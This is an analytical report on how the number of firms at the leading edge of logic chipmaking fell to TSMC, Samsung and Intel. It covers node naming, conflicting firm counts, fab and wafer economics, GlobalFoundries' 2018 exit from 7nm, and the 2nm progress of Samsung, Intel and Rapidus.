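# The consolidation of leading-edge logic chipmaking to three firms

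## What the leading edge is and how the firms on it are counted

The leading edge of chipmaking is the newest manufacturing process for logic chips that any company has in volume production. Around 2001, some two dozen companies worked at or near it. By 2020, three remained: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Hardly anyone disputes the count of three, but the earlier figure is less certain. Published counts for the process that was new in 2001 range from 19 to 72 firms, depending on which companies they include.

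### Chips, fabs and the companies that run them

Logic chips, such as the processor in a phone or the accelerator that trains an AI model, perform computations, while memory chips store data. Both are made from wafers, thin discs of silicon, in factories called fabs. Today's advanced fabs use wafers 300 millimetres across. Their machines build transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and then the wiring that connects them, one layer at a time. Yield is the share of chips on a finished wafer that work, and a process with a poor yield can lose money no matter how good its working chips are.

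Lithography machines use light to print the pattern for each layer of a chip. For the finest patterns, chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), compared with 193nm in the previous generation of machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines.

An integrated manufacturer designs chips and makes them in its own fabs, as Intel has always done. A fabless company, such as Nvidia or AMD, designs chips and hires a foundry to make them. TSMC is a foundry and sells no chips of its own. Samsung makes memory, designs some logic chips and runs a foundry. Intel has sold foundry services to outside customers since 2021. Because all three make chips for other companies, Semiconductor Engineering's *Intel Vs. Samsung Vs. TSMC* can refer to them as three leading-edge foundries, while other writers call them the last leading-edge manufacturers.

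### What a node name measures

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and name it in nanometres, such as 130nm, 7nm or 2nm. The names once referred to dimensions on the chip, which the journalist Samuel Moore identifies in *The Node Is Nonsense* as the gate length and the metal half-pitch. The gate length is roughly the distance that current has to cross inside a transistor, and the metal half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Through the 1970s and 1980s the two were about the same, so one number could stand for both. Engineers shrank them by about 30 percent per generation, which fitted twice as many transistors into the same area because 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49.

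Gate length and half-pitch diverged in the mid-1990s. Chipmakers shortened the gate more aggressively than any other feature to make transistors faster, so transistors at the 130nm node had 70nm gates. Later, gates became longer than the node name implied. Intel's 22nm node, introduced in 2011, had 26nm gates and a 40nm half-pitch. Intel (2021) dates the divergence to 1997. WikiChip's *Technology Node* gives a consistent example, an Intel process from that year that was sold as 250nm but had 200nm gates.

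The node names still fell at the old rate. According to EEJournal's *Intel's Semiconductor Secrets* (2017), each new name is the last one divided by the square root of two, so 20nm follows 28nm whether or not any feature has shrunk by that much. Some foundries kept their features nearly the same size, switched to a better type of transistor and took the next name, so 20nm, 16nm and 14nm processes from several companies had almost identical densities. In an industry roadmap that Moore cites, the 5nm node has gates spaced 48nm apart and wires spaced 36nm apart.

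Intel's process names also diverged from TSMC's. Cutress (2021) explains in *Intel's Process Roadmap to 2025* that Intel saved a new number for a full step and marked smaller improvements with plus signs (14+, 14++), while TSMC and Samsung gave new numbers to smaller steps as well. By 2021 the two schemes were about a generation apart. Intel's 10nm process had a peak density of 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 91.2 million for TSMC's 7nm process and 52.5 million for TSMC's 10nm process.

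Intel had tried to change the yardstick four years earlier. Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, asked every chipmaker to publish its transistor density, worked out from two standard circuits, a small one (a NAND gate) and a large one (a scan flip-flop):

density = 0.6 × (transistors in the NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop ÷ its area)

Bohr was a senior Intel engineer, and his formula put Intel's existing 14nm process level with the 10nm processes its rivals were about to launch. EEJournal thought the measure was more sensible than the node names but found its timing rather convenient. In July 2021 Intel instead renamed its own nodes. The improved version of its 10nm process became Intel 7, the planned 7nm became Intel 4, and the planned 5nm became Intel 20A, with the A standing for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre.

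A count of firms by node depends on these inconsistent names. Intel places its 18A process in the 2nm class, but it would have been "5+" under the old scheme, according to Cutress's list of old and new names. Intel counts as a 5nm and 3nm company only because the industry accepts Intel 4 and Intel 3 as equivalents. Counting Samsung at 5nm is also generous. Its 5nm process reached 126.9 million transistors per square millimetre, against 171.3 million for TSMC's, and Cutress treats it as a refinement of Samsung's 7nm. A strict ranking by density would have put only TSMC at the leading edge in 2021.

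### Three counts

Readers usually get the figure of about 25 firms from *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2019), which says that of 25 companies making cutting-edge chips at the start of the millennium, all but three had stopped investing enough to stay there. The paper's source is a 2017 slide presentation by Stacy Smith, who then ran manufacturing and sales at Intel. According to the trade publication The Next Platform, Smith told the press at that event that there were 25 such companies in 2003, half as many by 2012, and four in 2017. Smith was an executive at one of the surviving firms, and Intel held the event to argue that it was ahead. His count of 25 was for 2003, but people often attach it to the 130nm node, which had entered mass production two years earlier.

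WikiChip, an online reference work on chips, lists the companies that had a cutting-edge logic fab at each node. *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) uses a commercial database of fabs kept by the industry association SEMI and gets much larger counts.

| Node | Mass production began | Khan and Flynn: firms with current or planned capacity at this node or below, as of 2019 | WikiChip: named logic makers, to 45nm | Smith, as reported by The Next Platform, placed by year |
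|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180nm | 1999 | 94 | 27 | |
| 130nm | 2001 | 72 | 19 | |
| 90nm | 2003 | 48 | 14 | 25 (2003) |
| 65nm | 2005 | 36 | 14 | |
| 45nm | 2007 | 26 | 10 | |
| 32nm | 2009 | 20 | | |
| 22nm | 2012 | 16 | | about 12 (2012) |
| 16nm | 2014 | 12 | | |
| 10nm | 2016 | 5 | | 4 (2017) |
| 7nm | 2018 | 3 | | |
| 5nm | 2020 | 3 | | |

Much of the gap comes from the date of the count. Khan and Flynn counted the companies that could make chips at a given size or smaller in 2019. Their 130nm row would therefore include a firm that first reached 130nm in 2012, eleven years after the node was new. Eighteen of the 72 firms in that row have their headquarters in China, and many of them probably reached 130nm late. The count also omits companies that gave up their fabs before 2019. IBM is on WikiChip's list at 130nm, but GlobalFoundries, a US foundry, later took over its chip business. The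 figure of 72 is therefore a poor guide to how many companies were at the leading edge in 2001.

Every firm able to make 5nm chips is also counted in all the rows above, so the total in that column can only shrink as the node gets smaller. A table made in 1999 would also have shown fewer firms at smaller nodes. Khan and Flynn present the table as a record of firms dropping out over the decades. Firms did drop out, but a count made at successive dates, such as Smith's, is better evidence of that.

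Khan and Flynn also include companies that make no logic chips for sale. According to their notes, Japan's entire capacity at 16nm and below was a memory venture between Japanese and American companies, and most of the capacity they list under "other" countries belonged to research fabs in Italy and Belgium. The five firms counted at 10nm probably include memory makers too, since two are South Korean and two Taiwanese, while each country has only one firm at 7nm. The fall from twelve firms to three across the last few nodes is therefore partly due to memory makers that dropped out of the count but stayed in business.

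WikiChip's list comes closest to what most people mean when they ask how many firms are at the leading edge, since it covers only logic and follows the nodes in order. But it includes HLMC, a Chinese foundry, at 180nm and 90nm and not at 130nm, which suggests that HLMC was not keeping up with the leading edge. Smith's count of a dozen firms in 2012 is higher than the ten that WikiChip names at 45nm, a node from 2007, so Smith must have included companies a step or two behind, or makers of other kinds of chip. "Some two dozen" is a fair description of the early 2000s if it means companies within reach of the newest logic process. The number actually producing on it was closer to fifteen or twenty.

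The counts at the bottom of the table are higher because they include planned production. Khan and Flynn count three firms at 5nm, but they write in the same paper that only TSMC and Samsung were making 5nm chips and that Intel hoped to do so within several years. The two statements are consistent because the SEMI data record the smallest size planned for a fab, even if production has not begun.

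The underlying data are not fully reliable. The OECD's *The chip landscape* compared SEMI's database with a rival one from the research firm TechInsights and with what the companies publish. Samsung's website listed logic processes at 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 14nm and at several older nodes. For the same business, SEMI listed 3, 8, 9, 11 and 28nm, and TechInsights listed 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40 and 65nm. A search of SEMI's data for companies running a 5nm process would therefore miss Samsung. GlobalFoundries advertised nothing finer than 12nm, but SEMI listed it at 9nm, which would put it in the 10nm row of a table like the one above. The OECD also found that SEMI assigns a single node to each fab, often the finest it can run, which exaggerates capacity at the newest nodes. This distorts a count of firms less than a count of wafers, because a firm needs only one advanced fab to be counted.

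SemiAnalysis' *GlobalFoundries Is A Leading-Edge Foundry Despite Claims Otherwise* objects to the usual meaning of "leading edge", arguing that a company can lead in silicon photonics (chips that handle light), new materials or low-power designs without trying to make the smallest transistors. That is a reasonable judgement of engineering merit, but counting firms this way would be nearly useless for AI, because designers of the main AI processors want as many efficient transistors as a chip will hold, and only the newest logic nodes supply them.

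### The 2nm class

The newest node is the 2nm class, and the same three companies all started making chips on it in the second half of 2025. The gaps between their start dates depend on which milestone counts as the start. Cutress points out that a process can be ready for production, ramping up, or on sale in a finished product, and that companies choose which of these to announce.

Intel began mass production first, by at least one account. heise's *Manufacturing process 18A*, a report from a visit to the company's new Fab 52 in Arizona, dates the start of mass production there to July 2025, but adds that no such date is exact because a wafer takes several weeks to pass through the fab. Intel (2025) was more cautious that October, describing early production at its development site in Oregon followed by a ramp in Arizona that was to reach high volume by the end of the year. The first processors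 were due to ship by then and to be widely available from January 2026.

TSMC started volume production of its N2 process in the fourth quarter of 2025, on schedule according to its annual report. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025) places the work mainly at Fab 22, a production fab in Kaohsiung, and Williams's *2 nm Chip Ramp* notes that TSMC names another production fab, Fab 20, as a second site. Samsung reported that its foundry business began mass production of first-generation 2nm products in the same quarter.

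Chipmakers apply the label "2nm class" themselves, and a start date doesn't show how many wafers a line produces or what share of the chips work. The three companies may differ widely on both measures, but all the earlier counts lead to the same three names. The four companies left in 2017 were Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries gave up its 7nm process in 2018, and since then no fourth company has appeared at the newest node in the fab databases, WikiChip's list or the trade press.

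## Why most firms left the leading edge

The rising cost of fabs, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for the fall to three firms. Costs rose steeply, but by much less than the simplest economic model of entry would require for such a fall. The firms that left could also use foundries to make their chips.

### What a new node costs

An advanced fab cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s and low billions by the early 2000s, according to *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics. The paper puts the cost of a leading-edge fab in the United States today at $10–20 billion or more, and the economists Bown and Wang (2024) use a figure of about $20 billion. TSMC originally planned to spend $65 billion on three fabs in Arizona, or almost $22 billion each.

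CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, modelled the costs of TSMC's nodes as of 2020. Each fab cost in the table is CSET's capital cost per wafer of yearly capacity multiplied by 600,000 wafers a year.

| Node | Mass production began at TSMC | Capital per wafer of yearly capacity | Implied cost of a fab making 50,000 wafers a month | Price of a wafer in 2020 | Price of one large chip |
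|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12nm | 2015 | $11,220 | $6.7 billion | $3,984 | $331 |
| 10nm | 2017 | $13,169 | $7.9 billion | $5,992 | $274 |
| 7nm | 2018 | $14,267 | $8.6 billion | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5nm | 2020 | $16,746 | $10.0 billion | $16,988 | $238 |

The cost of building a fab of constant size rose by about half in five years. Some of the increase in headline fab prices must come from companies building bigger fabs. The 5nm row is the least certain, because SemiWiki's cost estimates match CSET's at 90nm but steadily diverge as the nodes get smaller.

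Lithography accounts for part of the rise in fab costs. An EUV machine cost about $120 million in 2020, and a 5nm wafer could need as many as fourteen layers printed with EUV light. ASML's newest model, known as high-NA, costs over $400 million. Besides building the fab, a firm must spend billions of dollars developing the process for each node. TSMC spent $6.4 billion on research and development in 2024.

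Customers also face a fixed cost, because they have to redesign a chip for each new process. Lower chip prices used to offset some of that cost. In CSET's model, the price of the same chip falls from $331 at 16nm to $233 at 7nm, since more copies fit on a wafer, but then rises to $238 at 5nm. A company moving from 7nm to 5nm therefore had to recover its design costs from better performance alone, either 15 percent more speed or 30 percent less power. Many products did not need either improvement, so foundries had fewer customers to share the cost of a new process.

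TSMC's spending is now far higher than these figures. In July 2026 it raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 70 to 80 percent for advanced processes (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). It had spent about $29 billion in 2024. In October it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44 percent but left the budget unchanged (*TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, Focus Taiwan, 2026). C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in July that developing a new node, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. A chipmaker therefore has to commit much of the money long before it knows what demand will be.

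### Why volume decides who can pay

A fab's cost per wafer depends heavily on how many wafers it makes. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and its owner writes it off over five years, at $4 billion a year. If the fab makes 50,000 wafers a month, that cost comes to about $6,700 per wafer. If it has orders for only 15,000 a month, the cost rises to about $22,200 per wafer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that TSMC sells a 3nm wafer for $17,000 to $22,000, with a median of $20,000. At those prices, the fab making 15,000 wafers a month would lose money before its owner had paid for materials, power or staff.

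The break-even point lies between the two. *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Pivot Explained* (Jones, 2018) puts depreciation at roughly 60 percent of the cost of a leading-edge wafer. That implies running costs of about $4,400 per wafer, on top of depreciation, when the fab is full. At a price of $20,000, each wafer then contributes about $15,600 towards the $4 billion, and the fab breaks even at around 21,400 wafers a month.

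The example exaggerates the cost disadvantage of a small firm, because a firm that expected to sell 15,000 wafers a month would build a smaller fab. Jones, who models chip costs, calculated that a 7nm fab in the United States was already past the steepest part of the cost curve at 15,000 wafers a month, and that a larger fab would save only several hundred dollars per wafer.

The cost of process development is harder to shrink, since a firm needs a complete working process however few wafers it sells. A development budget of $2 billion a year, less than a third of TSMC's research budget in 2024, would add about $3,300 to the cost of each wafer for a firm making 50,000 a month and $11,100 for one making 15,000. The higher figure exceeds the full price of a 7nm wafer in CSET's model. Small firms at the leading edge struggled mainly because of development costs and the risk of idle machines,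 and less because of the size of their buildings.

### Do rising costs explain the exits?

Economists have a simple model of how many firms a market can support. In Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to produce and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. Let customers spend a total of S, and let each firm pay a fixed cost F to take part. With N identical firms, the profit margin is 1/N of the price, so the industry earns S/N above its running costs and each firm earns S/N². New firms enter until that profit only just covers the fixed cost:

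S/N² = F, and so N = √(S/F)

*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives the same formula. For the number of firms (N) to fall from 25 to 3, the ratio of market size to fixed costs (S/F) has to fall from 625 to 9, so fixed costs must rise about 69-fold relative to the market.

Fab costs did not rise nearly enough for the model to predict a fall to three firms. If a fab cost $2 billion in the early 2000s and costs $20 billion now, the cost has risen tenfold, but sales grew too. ICLE reports that US chip companies' combined spending on capital and research rose from about $28 billion in 2001 to $119.5 billion in 2024 while staying near 30 percent of sales, so sales must have risen about fourfold. Fixed cost therefore roughly doubled relative to the market, and the model predicts a fall from 25 firms to about 16. If sales had not grown at all, it would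 still predict eight. With fourfold sales growth, the fixed cost would have had to reach nearly $600 billion for the model to predict three.

This test is rough because US chip sales include memory and older logic chips, and F should include process development as well as the fab. The starting number of firms is also debatable, but starting with the fifteen or twenty that were probably producing on the newest node still requires a 25- to 44-fold rise. Better data could not close a gap that wide, so the price of a fab cannot be the full explanation.

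Learning may be one reason most firms left the leading edge. Chipmakers find and remove defects as they process more wafers, so the firm with the highest volume tends to have the lowest costs. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) estimates a learning rate of around 22 percent from industry data for 2004 to 2019, which usually means that unit cost falls by that much each time cumulative output doubles. At that rate, a firm that has made 50,000 wafers a month would have costs about 35 percent below those of a rival that started at the same time and made 15,000. But the paper also finds that much of the learning spreads to firms in other countries, probably through shared customers and suppliers, technology licences and the hiring of engineers. This spread helps firms that are behind, as long as the leaders and their governments allow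 it.

Reaching a node early brings a further cost advantage. By 2020 TSMC had already depreciated part of its 7nm equipment, and CSET estimated its capital cost at $2,330 per 7nm wafer. At the same depreciation rate, a newcomer with new machines would have had a capital cost of about $3,600 per wafer.

Customers also tend to gather at the best foundry. Wei told analysts that a customer can't switch foundries as easily as a shopper can buy milk at another store. The customer has to learn the process, run test chips and plan capacity with the foundry, which takes about five years. A cautious customer will therefore pick the foundry it expects to be ahead several years from now, and its orders help keep that foundry ahead. Prices reflected this by 2019, when TSMC was the only dedicated foundry making 7nm chips. Its revenue per wafer was 13 percent higher than in 2014, according to EMSNow's *Revenue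 per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*. At UMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, which had stopped at older nodes, it was 14 and 19 percent lower, respectively.

The economist John Sutton made a more general argument in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 2007, first published in 1991). In the simple model, technology sets the fixed cost, but Sutton argued that in some industries the firms set it themselves. If customers will switch to a better product, a bigger market makes it worth spending more on quality, and rivals have to match the spending or lose their customers. As the market grows, the same few firms then spend more to compete. In Ford and Stern's version of the model, the number of firms rises with the market up to a critical size and then slowly falls. In their numerical example, the decline starts at about three firms, though that number depends on parameters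 they chose for illustration. Buyers still gain, because quality improves faster than prices rise.

Sutton's evidence came from advertising spending in twenty food and drink markets across six countries. Chipmaking is a very different industry, but process development is like advertising in the relevant respect, because a firm pays for it up front and uses it to win customers from rivals.

The two models predict different outcomes when demand booms. If sales double and fixed costs stay the same, the simple model allows a fourth firm, whereas in Sutton's model the leaders raise their spending and no new firm enters. TSMC has behaved much as Sutton's model predicts. Its capital spending has been 30 to 50 percent of revenue since 2009, according to ICLE, and if fixed costs grow in step with the market, the formula gives the same number of firms however large the market becomes. *台积电法说会* (张,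 2026) reports that Wei said in October that TSMC did not intend to leave business for others.

Much of that capital spending buys extra capacity, though, which a company would need in a boom whether or not it was trying to outspend its rivals. The current boom can't settle the matter yet either, because the lead time is five to seven years, and a firm that decided to enter in 2024 would not reach volume production before 2029. The boom has already attracted Terafab, a fab project backed by Elon Musk. In October TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC ran the fabs. The longer record supports Sutton, since sales grew about fourfold over two decades in which most of the firms left.

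### The foundry as a way out

Rising costs gave companies a reason to stop building fabs, and foundries, which make chips for other companies, let them do so and stay in the chip business. Until the late 1980s, a company with a new chip design generally needed its own fab. TSMC, founded in 1987, was the first company to work purely as a foundry. Paolo Gargini, a former Intel executive who heads the industry's technology roadmap, told Communications of the ACM that TSMC began with older processes and work that the leading companies did not want. By about 2000, he said, it was close to catching up with them.

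Common design software and process design kits made it practical for one company to design chips and another to manufacture them. A process design kit is a set of files and rules that lets an outside engineer design for a foundry's process without knowing its secrets. Fabless customers paid per wafer instead of bearing the fixed cost of a fab. The foundry could pool orders from many customers and keep its machines busy when one customer had a bad year.

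The foundry model was itself a cause of the consolidation. An integrated manufacturer that could no longer afford the next node could have a foundry make its chips instead of merging, sharing a fab with a competitor or letting its products fall behind. Each company that did this added to a foundry's volume, which made the foundry harder for the remaining manufacturers to match.

AMD left chip manufacturing at the end of the 2000s, when it spun off its fabs as GlobalFoundries. In 2015 GlobalFoundries took over IBM's chip manufacturing, including two fabs and a large group of researchers, and IBM paid it $1.5 billion as part of the deal. IBM evidently expected to lose more than that by keeping the business. IBM continued to design its own processors, and GlobalFoundries developed a special version of its 14nm process to make them.

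### GlobalFoundries stops at 12nm

GlobalFoundries had already fallen behind in the early 2010s, when it abandoned its own 14nm process and licensed Samsung's. It ran the licensed process at Fab 8 in Malta, New York, and later refined it into a 12nm version. Around 2016, it began developing its own 7nm process with the researchers from IBM. It planned three generations of this process, the first using older lithography and the others using progressively more EUV.

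On 27 August 2018 GlobalFoundries put its 7nm programme on hold indefinitely. It also ended its work on 5nm and 3nm and announced that it would cut about 5 percent of its staff. *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* (Shilov and Cutress, 2018) reports that customers had been due to submit their first finished 7nm designs in the fourth quarter of that year. Fab 8 already had two EUV machines. Gary Patton, the company's chief technology officer, told Shilov and Cutress that technical problems had played no part in the decision.

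Tom Caulfield, who had become chief executive that March, gave the public reasons in a statement from GlobalFoundries (2018). He said designing for a new node had become so expensive that customers were staying on each one longer, and fewer of them wanted the most advanced node. A month later, at a company conference that Jones attended, Caulfield said he had visited customers after taking the job and found little commitment to the 7nm process. Many never intended to use 7nm, and those that did would need more wafers than GlobalFoundries could make. Others worried that 7nm would use up the money for the processes they used.

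Caulfield also said that reaching 12,000 wafers a month would take another $3 billion. The company could fund half of that from its cash flow but would have to borrow the rest, and the expected return was poor. Reports had put the planned capacity at 15,000 wafers a month, compared with about 34,000 for the average 300mm foundry fab.

The company also could not stop after one more node, since customers would not design for 7nm without a promise of 5nm and 3nm to follow. Shilov and Cutress put the cost of more fab space and another node or two at $10–15 billion. The company's owner, the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, would have had to provide that money. It had already put in well over $20 billion in ten years and wanted a profit, but the company's operating loss had grown from 8 percent of revenue in 2016 to 27 percent in 2017. Revenue in 2017 was about $6.2 billion, while Gargini thought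 a company probably needed $30 billion a year or more to stay at the leading edge.

AMD, GlobalFoundries' largest customer, was already leaving when GlobalFoundries announced that it would halt 7nm development. AMD had designed its first 7nm product for TSMC's process from the start, and on the day of the announcement it said it would concentrate its 7nm work there, as reported in IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*. Shilov and Cutress expected AMD's remaining orders to wind down over 2019 and 2020. GlobalFoundries also made its custom-chip design arm a separate subsidiary so that the arm could have chips made by other foundries at 7nm and beyond.

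GlobalFoundries probably could have made first-generation 7nm chips, late and in small numbers, but it seems to have declined to pay for a business that was likely to lose money. Jones compared the transistor densities it had published with those of its rivals and judged the process competitive. But the evidence that development was going well came largely from the company, and the schedule had slipped. In 2016 it promised early production for the start of 2018. In June 2018 it was still forecasting a volume ramp that year, although the dates for customers' first designs made that almost impossible. It never made a 7nm chip for a customer, so nobody outside the company knows what its yield would have been. The later generations, which were to use EUV heavily, were even further off.

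GlobalFoundries has survived as a maker of specialised chips on older nodes. Its revenue per wafer in 2019 was 2 percent below the 2014 level, a much smaller fall than at UMC or SMIC. It listed its shares in New York in 2021 and reported its first annual profit for 2022. In 2018 it presented a forecast that 7nm and smaller nodes would make up less than a quarter of foundry sales in 2022, but by the second quarter of 2026 they made up 77 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue. At 12,000 or 15,000 wafers a month, GlobalFoundries would have had only a small share of that business, and to keep it the company would have had to pay for 5nm and 3nm as well.

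## What it takes to stay on the leading edge or to enter it

A chipmaker at the leading edge has to make a working transistor, then a working memory cell and test chips, then finished chips in volume at a good yield. To pay for the next node, it also needs outside customers who commit to buying in volume. Companies announce each of these steps as progress towards "2nm", but the first can come years before the last.

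| 2nm class, December 2026 | Working transistor | Working memory and test chips | Volume production | Outside customers committed to volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Yes | Yes | Since late 2025 | Many, including Apple |
| Samsung | Yes | Yes | Since late 2025, with doubts about yield | Tesla |
| Intel | Yes | Yes | Since 2025, mostly its own processors | One signed in November 2026, unnamed |
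| Rapidus | Since July 2025 | Reportedly no working memory cell in November 2026 | Planned to start between October 2027 and March 2028 | None as of July 2026 |

### Why a working transistor is only the start

Every advanced processor contains static random-access memory (SRAM), a fast memory that stores data close to the circuits that use it. One processor can have hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, according to 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026). Each cell consists of several transistors whose electrical behaviour must match closely, so a small manufacturing variation can stop the cell from storing data.

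TSMC's next node, A14, illustrates the standard a leading-edge process must meet. In July 2026 TSMC reported a yield of close to 90 percent on a 256-megabit SRAM, which has about 268 million cells. If a single bad cell ruined the memory, that yield would allow only about one failure in 2.5 billion cells. Spare rows can replace faulty ones, so the actual requirement is looser, but a few working transistors still couldn't show that a process meets it. TSMC reached this yield before risk production, when a chipmaker runs small batches to prove a process. It plans risk production for 2027 and volume production for 2028.

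Yield also depends on the size of the chip. Suppose a process yields 60 percent on a phone chip of one square centimetre. If defects fall at random, its yield on an AI accelerator of eight square centimetres is 0.6⁸, or less than 2 percent, because all eight square centimetres must be free of defects. A process that yields 90 percent on the phone chip would yield 43 percent on the accelerator. Defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits, which narrows the gap. Even so, a foundry can succeed with phone chips and still be unable to make large AI chips at an acceptable price.

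### Samsung

TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, put Samsung's 2nm yield at 55 to 60 percent in November 2025. If that figure was for a phone chip, it would be a weak starting point for making large AI chips. Samsung may have improved its yield since then.

Samsung's experience at 3nm shows that starting early helps little without good yields. Samsung began 3nm production in mid-2022, before TSMC, and was the first to use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. TSMC did not adopt them until 2nm. But Samsung's yields were poor, and Qualcomm and Nvidia, whose main chips Samsung had previously made, bought from TSMC instead.

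Samsung won its most important outside order in July 2025, a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla at its new fab in Taylor, Texas, through the end of 2033. The contract averages about $2 billion a year, which would buy about 8,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each, Epoch AI's estimate of the price for TSMC's 3nm process. The $20 billion fab in the earlier example needed 21,400 a month to break even. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the contract sum a minimum and expected to buy several times as much. Samsung will need those extra orders, or other large customers, to fill a fab the size of the one in the example.

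Samsung can afford to wait because it also makes memory chips, which are extremely profitable in the current AI boom. On the July call, Wei joked that he was jealous of an 86 percent gross margin in the memory business. TSMC had just reported 67.7 percent. Few companies could fund a struggling foundry for as long. But according to TrendForce, Samsung has postponed its 1.4nm process to 2029, a year after TSMC plans to start A14.

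### Intel

Intel lost its lead at 10nm. It tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as at 14nm while still using the older 193nm light, so it had to print the finest layers in several exposures. It shipped a few 10nm processors in 2018, but yields were too low for volume production until 2019, about three years behind the original plan. TSMC had started making its comparable 7nm chips in 2018.

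Intel has returned to volume production at the newest node with its 18A process. Most of the output so far is Intel's own processors, which is weaker evidence of the process's quality than orders from outside customers would be. This is because Intel's designers and process engineers can adjust to each other, and the company has a reason to use its own fabs even when a competitor's would be better.

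Intel announced its first outside customer for 18A more than a year after production began. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the deal on 18 November 2026 without naming the client. Intel's chief technology officer later said the customer would use 18A-P, an improved version that had entered risk production in June. The Japanese chip designer Socionext had already announced in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P, and Intel did not explain why the new customer counted as the first. Perhaps Socionext had agreed to develop chips and the new customer had agreed to buy them, but a signed deal alone does not show how many wafers a customer will order. Press reports have linked Apple to 18A-P for future Mac processors, but neither Apple nor Intel has confirmed this.

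In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might pause or cancel 14A, the node after 18A, if it could not win a significant outside customer. By that November, TrendForce had relayed a press report that 14A was matching 18A in performance and yield nearly a year ahead of schedule. Good early yields make the process easier to sell, but Intel still needs outside customers to help pay for the fabs.

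The US government became one of Intel's largest shareholders in August 2025, when it took about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not paid. That is less than half the cost of one leading-edge fab. The stake may help Intel more as a signal than as funding, because American chip designers have a political reason to buy from a company their government partly owns, and customers can be more confident that it will survive.

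### Rapidus

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make leading-edge logic chips in Japan. Japan's share of the world chip market had fallen from about 50 percent in the 1980s to less than 10 percent (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026, *Analysis-Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*). No company had built a leading-edge logic business from scratch in decades. Rapidus announced a partnership with IBM in December 2022, and Prime Minister Kishida promised immediately afterwards full state support for investment in mass production (Government of Japan, 2024).

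Rapidus licensed its 2nm process from IBM, which gave up its fabs in 2015 but continued to develop new transistors in its laboratories. IBM had shown that the process worked on a small scale but had no fab to make chips with it in volume, so Rapidus has to learn to do that itself.

#### The money

Rapidus's eight founders initially invested a total of only ¥7.3 billion, according to TrendForce. All eight invested more in a later round, and 24 other companies joined them, including Canon and Kyocera, but many investors were still waiting to see how the project went. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) puts a February 2026 funding round at ¥267.6 billion.

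The Japanese state has provided most of Rapidus's funding. Japan's industry ministry approved another ¥631.5 billion in April 2026, and TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) reports a further ¥150 billion in June, which brought total state support to ¥2.6 trillion. Even if private investors had supplied the entire February round, that total would be more than nine times what they and the founders had put in.

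Rapidus originally estimated that reaching mass production would cost about ¥5 trillion, so the public money covers roughly half. Okasaka and Nussey value the state's support at $15 billion. TSMC spent $15.7 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

#### The technology

Rapidus started its pilot line in Chitose, Hokkaido, in April 2025. That July it made its first 2nm transistors, but its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not tell reporters how many of the prototype chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025). Design & Reuse reports that the company then gave early customers a preliminary process design kit. In March 2026 its chief technology officer spoke of narrowing the gap with TSMC to about six months at the 1nm node.

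In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Rapidus had still not made a working SRAM cell. People familiar with the project told Bloomberg that Rapidus had needed to do so by the summer to stay on schedule. A spokesperson did not confirm or deny the report, but said that Rapidus was still working towards mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028) and that its research was confidential (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026).

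Rapidus compares poorly with TSMC. TSMC had a large SRAM yielding close to 90 percent at least 17 months before planned volume production of A14. Bloomberg reported that Rapidus did not have a single working cell 11 to 16 months before its own start date. The report relies on anonymous sources, and Rapidus may have solved the problem since.

On 3 December Nikkei reported that Rapidus's high-performance chips for AI data centres would be delayed to fiscal 2028 or later (Faisal, 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*). According to Nikkei, Rapidus had planned to release two design kits in fiscal 2026, a standard one for cars and robots and a more complex one for AI chips. It now expects to deliver the standard kit as early as the start of 2027 and the AI kit around 2028. Standard chips will still enter production in the second half of fiscal 2027, probably in small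 volumes.

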